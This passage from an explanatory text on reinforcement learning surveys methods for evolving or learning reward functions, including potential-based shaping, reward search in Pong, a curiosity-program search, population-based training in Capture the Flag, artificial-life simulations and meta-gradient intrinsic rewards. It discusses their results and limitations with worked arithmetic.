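Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, restricted their search to potential-based shaping, which speeds up learning without changing the best policy. The designer, or here the search, gives each state s a potential Φ(s), and a step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

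γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a path of T steps, the potentials in between cancel, and the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, the first term approaches zero if the potentials are bounded. The second term depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can change. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

A badly chosen potential can delay learning, but it can't make riding in circles the best policy. However, a search over potentials can't find rewards like the best one in the corridor experiment.

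Elfwing and colleagues evolved the learner's settings together with the potential. Bai and colleagues report that the search used a genetic algorithm and that the learner was Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, in a food-capturing task. Evolving both makes a good reward less likely to lose only because of unsuitable settings, but the winning reward was selected together with its settings and may not work as well with others.

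### Scoring candidates and choosing survivors

An agent's lifetime fitness depends partly on luck, so the outer loop averages fitness over several lifetimes. If n lifetimes are independent and their fitness has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average is σ/√n. With σ = 10, averaging 25 lifetimes gives a standard error of 2, and reducing it to 1 takes 100 lifetimes. With a fixed total number of lifetimes, the designer can score many candidates roughly or a few accurately.

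Strict selection, which keeps only the top few candidates, saves computation but discards any that had bad luck or started slowly. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) uses a more lenient rule that removes only the worst candidate for each goal in each round.

They tested it on the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Their general method lets the reward mutate at any time step, but for this experiment they divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. Each candidate reward function assigned a reward of 0 or 1 to each region, so there were only eight candidates. The candidate 100, for example, gives a reward of 1 at each step when the ball is behind the opponent's paddle and 0 otherwise.

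The agents used DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the values from screen pixels. The search had three fitness functions: points won, points lost, and the time until either player lost a point, which the researchers call cooperation. It began with three random candidates. After the agents had trained for 2 million steps, the researchers tested each one for 100,000 steps, removed the worst candidate for each fitness function and added two new ones. They repeated this after every further million steps until one candidate remained for each fitness function.

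The survivors were 100 for winning, 000 for losing and 110 for cooperation. The researchers also trained agents on all eight rewards without removing any, and compared them with agents that received a reward only at the moment of scoring. These are averages over eight tests:

| Reward | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| 110 | 180 | 370 | 187 |
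| 010 | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| 000 | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| 101 | 0 | 1,366 | 73 |
| Only on scoring | 361 | 560 | 112 |
| None (random play) | 64 | 981 | 96 |

The reward of 110 is a less obvious choice for cooperation than 010, but it produced rallies of the same average length and twice as many points won. Agents rewarded only on scoring did slightly better on average than those with the reward of 100, but less consistently. After 3 million steps, one of these agents scored no points because it kept its paddle near the bottom of the screen. Muszyński and colleagues calculate that this one bad test would have kept the reward out of the final round 39% of the time.

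When the fitness function counted lost points, the winning reward was 000, which is no reward at all. The agent lost nearly every point because it had nothing to learn from, and the fitness function couldn't distinguish this from learning to lose.

In Muszyński and colleagues' search, stopping at a different time could have changed the winner for two of the three goals. When the goal was to lose points, agents with 000 led those with 101 by 1,382 points lost to 1,380 after 8 million steps, but trailed by 1,374 to 1,382 a million steps later. For cooperation, 110 led 010 by 253 steps per point to 181 at 8 million steps, but trailed by 223 to 229 at 9 million. These scores leave room to doubt their view that the choices made along the way had little effect on the outcome.

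### A search for curiosity

The rewards described so far depended on a few features of one game. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for programs that produce curiosity in very different environments. They listed all the short programs in a specially designed language and worked out which were worth testing, instead of using mutation or crossover.

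For example, the language can express random network distillation, a method designed by people. It uses two neural networks that receive the agent's current observation. One network has random weights that never change, and the other learns to produce the same output. The reward is the difference between the two outputs. It is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the second network learns, so the agent moves on to somewhere new. The networks' weights work as a memory of where the agent has been.

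A program in the language connects up to seven modules of this kind. Some are neural networks, some store recent observations and others do arithmetic, such as measuring a distance. The program's inputs are an action and the states before and after it. The modules adapt to the type of data, so the same program can run on images from a grid world or on the joint angles of a simulated robot. The language leaves out several known kinds of curiosity, such as rewarding an agent for how quickly its predictions improve.

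The first phase of the search took place in a small room that the agent saw as an image. Fitness was the number of different squares it visited in 2,500 steps. Alet and colleagues reduced the work in several ways:

1. They fed pairs of programs the same made-up data and discarded duplicates, which they recognised by their identical outputs.
2. They discarded programs whose networks could succeed at their learning task without looking at the input. After this step, about 52,000 programs remained.
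3. They predicted each program's score from how often it used each operation, based on the ten most similar programs already tested. Nine times out of ten they tested the program with the best prediction next, and otherwise a random one. The correlation between predictions and scores was only 0.54 on a separate test set, but they estimated that testing half of the programs would find 88% of the top 1%.
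4. They stopped a run early if its score fell clearly below those of the best programs at the same stage.

The search tested 26,000 programs in 13 days of GPU time, spread over 32 GPUs. Every program used the same sequence of random seeds across its trials, so none benefited from luckier starting weights. Most programs did poorly, and only about 0.5% were clearly better than the rest.

The best program, which Alet and colleagues call FAST, uses five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows the action. The reward is the difference between the network's predictions for the new state and the old one. Since the network gradually learns to imitate the agent's policy, the reward is high when the agent moves between states where it would act differently. Of the top 16 programs, 13 were versions of FAST.

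The other three were versions of a more complicated program with three networks. One has fixed random weights, one learns, roughly, to predict forwards in time, and one learns to predict backwards. The program passes the old and new states through the forward and backward networks and rewards the difference between their outputs. This difference is large when the networks predict poorly, as in places the agent hasn't visited, and when the agent has moved to a very different state. Alet and colleagues hadn't seen this program or FAST before. They suggest that people had thought FAST too simple to work, and that this program would be hard for a person to invent.

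Curiosity alone doesn't complete a task, so the researchers also searched for a formula that combines the curiosity reward i with the task's own reward r. The best of 2,500 was

[(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i)

where t is the agent's age in steps and T is the length of its life. When i is small, this is close to (1 − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r. A newborn agent gets only the curiosity reward, an agent halfway through its life gets half of each, and at the end only the task counts. The formula requires the length of the agent's life in advance.

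The researchers then took the 2,000 best programs from the grid world to two harder tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft and swinging up a jointed arm. More than 90% of the programs that had done clearly well at exploring the room also did well on both. Finally, they tested the top 16 on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper". The ranges below extend one standard deviation around the average reward:

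| Curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Designed by people | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs performed about as well as published methods on the robots and the spacecraft, and better on the arm. It is impressive that programs found in a single room transferred to bodies with different senses and movements. However, each program had only two trials on the robots, and the spacecraft was not a fully held-out environment because the researchers had used it to choose the combining formula. The language also contained much of what people had already learned about building curiosity, including networks trained on prediction errors.

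### What a search costs

If every learner starts afresh and lives a full lifetime, the number of simulated steps is

candidates × environments × seeds × steps per lifetime

A seed sets the random choices in one run, so the number of seeds is the number of lifetimes for each candidate in each environment. Multiplying these numbers for the curiosity search gives the upper limits below. The actual totals were lower because the researchers stopped weak programs early.

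| Stage | Programs | Seeds | Steps per lifetime | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 26,000 | 5 | 2,500 | 325 million |
| Spacecraft | 2,000 | 2 | 37,500 | 150 million |
| Jointed arm | 2,000 | 2 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Ant and hopper | 16 | 2 for each robot | 500,000 | 32 million |

The total is 707 million steps. Testing all 26,000 programs in all five environments would have taken about 57 billion, or 80 times as many. The saving depends on performance in the room predicting performance on the other tasks. A program that explored the room badly but would have suited the robots was never tested on them. Alet and colleagues accepted this loss because they wanted programs that work everywhere.

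Steps also differ greatly in how much computation they take. The search of 54,000 rewards for opening boxes took about 108 billion steps in the condition with 10,000-step lifetimes, but a step in a small grid with a table of values takes very little computation, far less than a step with a neural network that processes images.

Shortening lifetimes is the most obvious way to save computation, but it can change which reward is best. In Sorg's world of worms and fish, the best reward for lives of 25,000 steps was different from the best for 26,000, so a search with the shorter lives would have found the wrong reward for the longer ones.

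### Evolving the reward while the agents learn

Evolving the reward during a single training run also reduces computation. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) did this in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, using agents that played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena.

Two teams of two try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and tagging an opponent sends them back to their starting point. A game lasts five minutes, or 4,500 steps for each agent, on a randomly generated map. The fitness function was the probability of winning. Agents rewarded only for the result of each game learned nothing because that reward was too sparse.

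The researchers therefore gave each agent a reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or losing a flag to the other team. Each agent had its own weight for each kind of event. The starting weights had random sizes between 0.1 and 10, and were positive for good events and negative for bad ones.

Thirty agents learned at the same time by playing with and against each other, mostly in games between agents of similar skill. From the results, the researchers estimated each agent's chance of beating another. The population then evolved as follows:

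1. Compare an agent with another one chosen at random.
2. If its estimated chance of winning is below 70%, the losing agent copies the better agent's neural network, reward weights and learning settings.
3. Change each copied weight by 20% up or down with a probability of 5%. Most of the learning settings mutate in the same way.
4. Let the agent play 1,000 games before it can change again.

Each agent trained for 2 billion steps, or about 450,000 games. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled, and the agents defended their base more often towards the end of training. A search that fixes one reward for a whole lifetime can't find a schedule like this unless the reward function takes the agent's age as an input.

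The search was still limited to the 13 events, so no weight could reward exploring the map, for instance. Changing a weight by 20% also never changes its sign, so no agent could acquire a reward for being tagged, even if being tagged sometimes helped by returning it to its base quickly.

The trained agents won more often than human players on maps that neither had seen. Much of this success came from parts of the design other than the evolved weights, such as a neural network that worked on two timescales. A separate test, in which pairs of agents collected flags without opponents, gives a better idea of what the weights contributed. The agents hadn't trained on this version of the game. Agents from a population that used Quake's standard points as their reward captured 14 flags per match on average. Agents with evolved weights but otherwise the same setup captured 23, and adding the network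 with two timescales raised this to 37.

The whole search took no more steps than training 30 agents once, or 60 billion steps at 2 billion per agent, because agents that fell behind copied what others in the population had learned. A search that trained every agent from scratch would need 60 billion steps for each generation of 30 candidates, or 3 trillion for fifty generations.

As in other Lamarckian searches, an inherited policy can make a poor reward look good. This method also favours quick results. Bai and colleagues warn that population-based training can lose "late bloomers", which start slowly but would end up ahead. In the boxes experiment where food appeared only halfway through life, every agent had a fitness of zero until then, so an early comparison would not have favoured the ones that were learning to open boxes. One later method, FIRE PBT, tries to correct for this by also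 measuring how fast each agent is improving.

Jaderberg and colleagues list greedy selection and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as limitations. When agents copy each other repeatedly, most of them soon descend from a few early winners, so the search explores fewer possibilities than thirty separate candidates would.

The population also doesn't produce a reward function ready for reuse. The final weights suited agents that already played well and had learned under earlier weights. A new agent might need the early emphasis on picking up the flag. The tournaments with human players tested only the trained agents, so their results can't be used to judge whether the final weights would teach a new agent to play. Testing that would mean training new agents from scratch on the final weights, which would take up to 2 billion steps each.

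## Drives that evolve among agents living in one world

In the Capture the Flag experiment, agents learned side by side, but the researchers still estimated each agent's chance of winning and used it to decide whose reward weights to copy. Some simulations leave this calculation out. Their agents share a world, gain energy by eating, and spend it by moving and staying alive. An agent with plenty of energy is likely to have a child, which inherits its reward function with small random changes, and an agent that runs short of energy is likely to die. A reward function becomes common if the agents that have it leave many descendants.

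### Fitness without a score

In a shared world, an agent's fitness is the number of descendants it leaves, which depends on the other agents. Suppose a fig-eater is born with a mutation that makes figs twice as rewarding. Animals with the mutation learn to reach ripe figs sooner and leave 1.2 surviving young each, while the others leave 1. After 20 generations, the mutant line has grown about 38-fold relative to the rest. By then nearly every animal in the forest has the stronger appetite, the figs disappear sooner, and each animal eats about as much as its ancestors did. The average number of surviving young falls back to 1 because the forest can't feed any more animals. The mutation still makes figs twice as rewarding but no longer gives its bearers an advantage.

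*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) expresses this in terms of the optimal reward problem. For any one agent, the environment includes the policies of all the others. An agent has a well-defined optimal reward function if it is the only one learning, because its environment then stays the same. When all the agents learn, the fitness of a given behaviour changes over time, and so does the best reward function. The score J(r) becomes J(r, m), where m is the current mix of other agents. A reward function that does best in one mix may spread and change the mix so that a different one does best, in which case evolution has no clear fixed point.

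### An inherited evaluation and a learned behaviour

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman used an early simulation of this kind to study whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Each organism inherited the starting weights of two neural networks. The action network chose what to do and changed through learning. The evaluation network guided that learning and stayed fixed for life, so it served as a reward function. Organisms passed the evaluation network to their young, but not what they had learned.

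Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit.

In this design, organisms also inherit the starting weights of the action network, so evolution can build behaviour directly. As in other searches where agents inherit policies, the inherited behaviour can hide a poor reward. Newborns that already walk towards food will eat even if their evaluation network rates food badly, so mutations that spoil the rating can accumulate.

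### A food drive from births and deaths

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) gave every newborn a policy network with random weights, so that no behaviour was inherited. Their agents are discs in a flat, walled world. A disc moves by pushing with its left and right sides, senses objects in front of it and eats food by touching it with its front. Each item of food adds 1 to the disc's energy. Each step subtracts 0.001 for staying alive, plus 0.00002 times the strength of the push.

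The reward function has two inherited weights:

r = w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_move × (strength of push)

The founders' weights were random numbers close to zero. After that, the population changed by these rules:

1. At every step, each agent has a small chance of having a child, which rises with its energy. It also has a small chance of dying, which rises with age and as energy runs low.
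2. A child appears near its parent, if there is room, and takes 40% of the parent's energy.
3. The child inherits both weights with a random change to each. Most changes are tiny, but a few are large.
4. The child learns by reinforcement learning for the rest of its life, and its weights stay fixed.

Each run began with 50 agents and lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. The population usually stayed between 130 and 150.

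In all five runs, the weight on food became positive, and it was above 4 in most of the last 5,000 agents. When Kanagawa and Doya simulated mutation without selection, the weights drifted in every direction, so selection through births and deaths had produced the appetite for food.

The weight on movement evolved to be slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving helps newborns, which have not eaten yet and so have no other reason to move. They add that it could disrupt an older agent that has already learned to find food.

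The reward for moving may have outweighed the reward for eating in those two runs. An agent pushing as hard as it can on both sides has a push strength of about 113, so even a movement weight of 1 gives it a reward of about 1.1 per step. If its food weight is 4, a meal is worth less than four steps of hard pushing, and agents in this world ate only about once in a thousand steps. They may have survived largely because an agent that keeps moving among scattered food will run into some of it.

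### How food supply changed the rewards

Kanagawa and Doya repeated the experiment with areas of different sizes, in which the same amount of food regrew, and with food in different places:

| World | Reward for food | Reward for movement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Strongly positive | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Smaller area, denser food | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear tendency |
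| Larger area, sparser food | Positive | Positive or negative, tending to be lower than in the baseline |
| Food clustered in the centre | Hardly evolved | Hardly evolved |
| Food cluster that moves from corner to corner | Positive, as in the baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

Agents in the smaller area ate more than four times as much per step as those in the baseline. With food so easy to find, even agents with poor reward functions lived long enough to have children, so selection for better reward functions was weak. When food was clustered in the centre, being born near it may have mattered more than having a good reward function. Surviving was about as hard with the moving cluster as in the baseline, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why agents there evolved a dislike of movement. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that these agents depended more on learning, which favoured rewards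 that save energy.

They also added a second food to the baseline world that agents could tell from the first. When it supplied a fifth of the normal energy, the reward weight on it ranged from negative to positive. Disliking an edible food can be useful if it leaves more time to hunt for a better one. But when the second food was a poison that drained about half the energy a normal item supplied, most runs still evolved a positive reward for eating it. The reward for normal food was larger and stayed stable in all of these runs. It seems that one accurate reward kept the agents alive, and selection was too weak to correct an error in a less important one.

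The researchers did not score the agents in these experiments, but they chose a world in which selection could work. They set the agents' rates of energy use after test runs of about a million steps. Doubling the energy needed to move wiped out all ten test populations, and doubling the energy needed to stay alive wiped out nine out of ten. A food drive evolved only when food was neither so plentiful that the drive hardly mattered nor so scarce that the population died out.

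### Mothers that adjust the rewards they pass on

Random mutation is slow, and a population may die out before a useful change appears. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested a faster method in which mothers alter the inherited rewards according to their own experience. His agents live for up to 200 simulated seconds in a three-dimensional world with plants that grow and reproduce. They eat plants and each other, mate by touching, and collect objects. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven parts: eating, having offspring, pain, and changes in four kinds of possession. One kind is coins, which are useless but take time and energy to collect.

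Each agent inherits from its mother a weight for each part of the reward, along with an expectation of how much of that reward it should have accumulated by each age. When it becomes a mother itself, the rule works as follows:

1. Compare the reward accumulated so far from each part with the inherited expectation.
2. If it is higher than expected, give the child a slightly larger weight and a higher expectation for that part.
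3. If it is lower, give the child a slightly smaller weight and a lower expectation.

The weight for pain never changes. On its own, the rule would increase the reward for anything a mother did unusually often, whether or not it was useful. Births and deaths correct this. Mothers that waste time on coins tend to have fewer children, so the weight on coins falls at more births than it rises.

All the agents share a single policy network, which learns from everyone's experience and rewards. A newborn's low weight on coins is therefore just one contribution to what the whole population learns, a process Bailey compares to a majority vote. The discs, by contrast, each learned alone from their own inherited reward.

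Bailey began with hand-chosen weights of 0.3 for eating, 1 for having offspring and 0.3 for collecting a coin. Ten coins fell into the world every ten seconds, which did no harm. In a test without further learning, populations always died out at 50 coins or more because the agents spent too long collecting them. He then raised the supply steadily, to 107 coins per ten seconds after 10,000 seconds in a slower version and 150 in a faster one, and kept raising it after that. These are the shares of populations that survived:

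| What could change | Slower rise | Faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% of 10 | 0% of 10 |
| Behaviour | 0% of 10 | 0% of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 80% of 10 | 83% of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and bodies | 75% of 12 | 0% of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards postponed the collapse but didn't prevent it, because the agents kept learning to collect coins. When mothers could adjust the rewards, the weight on coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04 in most populations. Agents then picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food for them.

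Letting bodies evolve as well had mixed results. When the coin supply rose quickly, harmful variations in body traits appear to have wiped out populations before the rewards could adjust. When it rose slowly, the agents evolved to be smaller and shorter-lived, and their numbers grew enormously. Together they collected nearly all the coins again, a useless habit that their new bodies let them sustain.

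In another experiment, coins acted as vitamins that supplied energy and made reproduction more likely. The weight on coins rose to 1, the maximum, and the weight on eating fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less. All 12 populations survived, but a population that had lost most of its appetite for ordinary food would be badly prepared if the vitamins ran out. When coins were a weak poison, their weight fell to about 0.01 and 75% of the populations survived. All 12 populations given a strong poison died. Bailey attributes the difference to how fast the supply rose, but it rose faster in the strong-poison test than in the weak-poison one, so either the speed or the strength of the poison could be responsible.

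The rewards also changed appropriately when agents had never seen a coin. Starting from a weight of 0.001, the reward for useless coins stayed near zero, while the reward for vitamins climbed to its maximum.

So the rewards followed survival more closely here than they did for poison in the world of discs. But the agents started with a large advantage because their designer had already given them a reward of 1 for each child, which is close to rewarding fitness itself. They could also change only the weights on a list he had written.

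### Cooperation depends on who plays with whom

A drive to help others is harder to evolve than an appetite, because helping disadvantages the helper and benefits others. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using two five-player games. In Cleanup, players earn a reward for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, so players who pick everything at once ruin the orchard.

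Suppose that a player who cleans gives up 10 apples it could have picked and makes 20 more grow, which the five players share equally. Each player gets 4 of the extra apples, so the cleaner ends up 6 worse off and the others 4 better off. Within any group, players who don't clean do better than those who do. But if all five clean, each gains 20 apples and gives up 10, finishing 10 ahead of players in a group where nobody cleans. Whether a drive to clean can spread therefore depends on whether selection compares players within a group or compares whole groups.

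Wang and colleagues gave their agents this reward:

r = own reward + u(recent rewards of all five players)

Here u is a small neural network with two hidden units, whose weights evolve. A player's recent reward is a running total that fades over time, so an apple collected 27 steps ago counts about half as much as a new one. Depending on its weights, the network can make other players' success pleasant, unpleasant or irrelevant.

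This search used an explicit score instead of simulating births and deaths. A population of 50 policies learned quickly by reinforcement learning, while the reward networks evolved slowly. The researchers grouped players either at random or by how cooperative they had recently been, and gave them either their own reward networks or one network for the whole group. A player's own network evolved together with its policy, according to that player's total reward. The shared networks formed a separate population, and each one's score was the total reward of the group that used it.

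| Reward network | Grouping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | No reward in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | By cooperativeness | The same |
| One for each player | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One for each player | By cooperativeness | Very high in both |
| One for the whole group | Random | About as high |

Separate reward networks in random groups mostly evolved to be selfish, as the apple arithmetic predicts. Grouping agents by cooperativeness let cooperators benefit from one another, but it helped only if the agents' rewards could respond to other agents. The shared network worked in random groups because a network that made players clean got credit for everything the group gained. It also had to work with many different policies, and Wang and colleagues believe this kept it from fitting any particular ones.

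The two games produced different social rewards. In Cleanup, players only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. The Harvest network was more complicated, with large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way to keep others from taking too many apples. Simply valuing others' rewards would be a poor drive in Harvest, because a player who collects many apples may be destroying the orchard.

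Both routes to cooperation depended on choices made by the designers. For the first, they had to define a measure of cooperativeness. In Cleanup they used the time a player spent cleaning. In Harvest they used how far a player's reward fell below the group's average, so a selfish player who was bad at picking apples would also have counted as cooperative. For the second, they scored reward networks by the group's total reward, which built in concern for the group's welfare. Anyone who hopes to evolve kindness in an advanced AI would have to choose groups and scores too. The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, whereas animals have to guess from signs that others can fake.

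### Rewards derived from shared genes

Biologists explain much of the help between relatives by inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. Under Hamilton's rule, such help can spread when the recipient's reproductive gain, multiplied by its relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's reproductive loss. A designer can write this weighting by relatedness directly into the reward instead of searching for it.

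Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, did so by giving each agent a string of artificial genes. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus the other player's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes they have in common. Suppose that cooperating costs the agent c and gives the other player b. It then changes the agent's reward by

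hb − c

so cooperation pays when hb is greater than c. If c is 1 and b is 2, an agent gains 0.5 by cooperating with a player that shares three quarters of its genes, and loses 0.5 by cooperating with one that shares a quarter.

Rosseau and colleagues tested 64 Q-learning agents, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants. The agents could recognise one another but not see each other's genes. They learned to cooperate with the partners for which hb exceeded c. Without the added term, they all learned not to cooperate. In a second experiment, agents couldn't tell their partners apart, so they had to treat them all alike. They cooperated more when most of their connections were to agents with the same genes.

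The researchers point out that the first result matches Hamilton's rule, but the match follows from the reward they wrote. It shows that the agents learned to maximise that reward, not that evolution would produce it. Their h also differs from relatedness in biology, which measures how much more alike two individuals are than an average pair. Two random strings with two variants per gene match at half their genes on average, so under this reward an agent will help a typical stranger whenever b is more than twice c. Rosseau and colleagues propose a world in which agents reproduce and their genes mutate, but their experiments use fixed populations.

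Abrantes and colleagues had already put a similar reward into a world with births and deaths. At every step, a living agent's reward is the total of the fractions of genes it shares with each living agent, including itself. An agent with two living clones and one living relative that shares half its genes gets 1 for itself, 2 for the clones and 0.5 for the relative, or 3.5 in total. When an agent dies, it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later times counting for less. Nobody can know this final reward in advance, so the learning algorithm approximates it using the value estimates of surviving relatives.

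In the experiment, agents on a grid gathered food, fought, and had offspring once they had stored enough food. Each of five families had its own gene, which every child inherited unchanged, so any two agents were either clones or unrelated. An agent that killed another got half of the victim's food. Agents could see how closely related their neighbours were.

The agents' behaviour went through four stages during training. They first learned to survive and to attack others. As they became better at finding food, they reproduced more and met relatives more often, and violence within families rose. They then learned to spare their relatives, and lifespans peaked. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their food. An agent rewarded only for its own survival would have no reason to do this. Lifespans fell, but the population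 grew.

Abrantes and colleagues compared their method with using CMA-ES to search directly for a policy's weights. Agents trained with the evolutionary reward formed larger populations than the CMA-ES agents, and consistently drove the CMA-ES families to extinction when the two groups lived in the same world.

CMA-ES was searching for policies, not rewards, so this comparison doesn't show that a reward derived from fitness is better than an evolved one. Abrantes and colleagues say that their reward always points in the same direction as fitness but isn't guaranteed to be optimal. The bird that planned only to eat worms also had a reward that matched its fitness, yet it ate fewer worms than a bird that moved at random. The evolutionary reward also depends on a count of genes throughout the population, which a simulation can supply but an animal can't sense.

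## Learning a reward by gradient through the agent's own learning

To find out whether a random mutation improves a reward function, the outer loop has to run agents with the new reward and measure their fitness. But the designer of an artificial agent knows the exact formula by which it learns, and can use calculus to work out how a small change in the reward would alter what the agent learns, and how that would alter its fitness. The meta-gradient is the derivative of fitness with respect to the reward's parameters, taken through the agent's learning updates. An outer loop that follows it doesn't need a population of competing rewards.

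### The meta-gradient in a choice between two actions

The method suits agents that learn by policy gradient. Such an agent has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, that directly set the probability of each action. As it gains experience, it changes θ in the direction that raises its expected return. The learned reward has parameters η. J_in(θ; η) is the agent's expected return under the learned reward, and J_ex is its expected return under the task's own reward, which serves as fitness. Papers on the subject call the learned reward intrinsic and the task's reward extrinsic, whatever behaviour the learned reward encourages.

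Each round has two steps. The agent learns from the learned reward, with step size α:

θ′ = θ + α ∇J_in(θ; η)

Then the outer loop changes η in the direction of

dJ_ex/dη = (∂J_ex/∂θ′) × (∂θ′/∂η)

The first factor is how much a small change in the updated policy would change fitness. The second is how much a small change in the reward would change the updated policy.

Suppose an agent picks the first of two actions with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). It starts at θ = 0, so it picks each action half the time. The extrinsic reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The learned reward is η for the first and 0 for the second, and α is 1.

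- The agent's expected learned reward is ησ(θ). The slope of σ at zero is 0.25, so the update gives θ′ = 0.25η, and ∂θ′/∂η is 0.25.
- Fitness is σ(θ′). If η is 0, then θ′ is also 0, and the slope is again 0.25.
- The meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

Raising η to 0.01 moves θ′ to 0.0025 and the probability of the first action to 0.500625. This increase is 0.0625 times 0.01, which matches the derivative. Because the derivative is positive, the outer loop raises η, and the agent starts learning to prefer the first action. If the extrinsic reward were for the second action instead, the derivative would be −0.0625, and the outer loop would turn η into a penalty.

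With η at 0, the agent learns nothing, but the outer loop can still compute which way to change the reward, because the derivative depends on what the agent would learn if η changed. Only the reward function and the agent's update rule have to be differentiable. Policy-gradient methods estimate the first factor from experience, by crediting each action with the return that followed it, so the environment can be a video game and fitness can be just a score.

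### A planner that adjusts its reward as it lives

Sorg and colleagues applied a gradient of this kind to planners like the bird in the corridors. A planner works out each choice from its model and its reward instead of storing a policy. The reward therefore determines its behaviour through a known calculation, and Sorg and colleagues treated the weights in the reward as the parameters of the policy.

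The derivative is simple if the reward is a weighted sum of features. The derivative of a plan's value with respect to one weight is the discounted sum of that feature along the plan. Suppose one feature measures how long ago a place was last visited, and a plan leads to a place that scores 0.9 on it and then to one that scores 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total is 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1.66, so raising the weight by 0.1 raises the plan's value by 0.166. When the bird eats a worm, the method raises the weights on features that favoured the bird's recent choices over the alternatives, giving less credit to older choices.

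All of this happens in one lifetime. In most of the tests, the bird began with the fitness-based reward. When the bird could see the worm, changing the reward helped, as before, only if the bird planned too few steps ahead to reach it. With a separate reward value for each combination of situation and action, birds with any planning depth approached the best possible rate. A compact reward based on recent visits let birds with planning depths of three to five approach that rate faster, but shallower planners fell short of it.

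Sorg and colleagues also gave simulated birds a model that left out the walls between corridors. Adjusting the rewards eventually made up for the error, but learning took more than ten times as long, and the bird that ignored the model learned fastest. When the researchers hid the worm from the bird, planning with a fixed fitness-based reward was worse than not planning, and adjusting the reward helped at every planning depth. Adjusting the reward also helped an agent swing up a jointed arm.

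They proved that the method settles at a stable point, typically a local optimum, if the agent's model stays fixed, but in some experiments the bird was still learning its model. For each planning depth in the corridors, they chose the step size and one other setting by comparing results. A designer without good settings would have to search for them over many lifetimes.

### Atari games and simulated robots

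*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the approach from planners to agents that learn a policy. The agents learn from the extrinsic reward plus a small multiple of a learned reward. A neural network computes the learned reward from the agent's observations and actions, and the outer loop adjusts the network to raise only the extrinsic return.

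Calculating the first factor of the meta-gradient normally requires a second episode, played with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by reusing the first episode and correcting for the change in policy. For example, if an update raises the probability of an action from 0.50 to 0.55, each earlier choice of that action gets a weight of 1.1.

They tested this on 15 Atari video games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each. Agents with the learned reward outscored agents with only the game's score on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. On every game except Space Invaders and Asterix, they also beat agents that received a constant bonus for staying alive. But the researchers tried six values of one setting and four of another for the learned reward and reported the best results, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings. Choosing the best of up to 24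 combinations would produce some apparent gain even if the learned reward did nothing.

The tests on simulated robots are more convincing because the researchers used the same settings for all five bodies. To make learning harder, they withheld the task's reward and gave the agents the accumulated total every 20 steps. The learned reward improved performance on four bodies and reduced it on the four-legged Ant. In another test, agents trained on the learned reward alone. They did about as well as with both rewards on three bodies, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. So the reward network had learned much of the task, since a constant bonus for staying alive could not have taught these agents to move forward.

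In each run, however, the reward and the policy developed together on a single task. As with the evolved weights in Capture the Flag, the final reward suited an agent that had already learned. Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether a new agent could learn from it.

### A reward that depends on the whole lifetime

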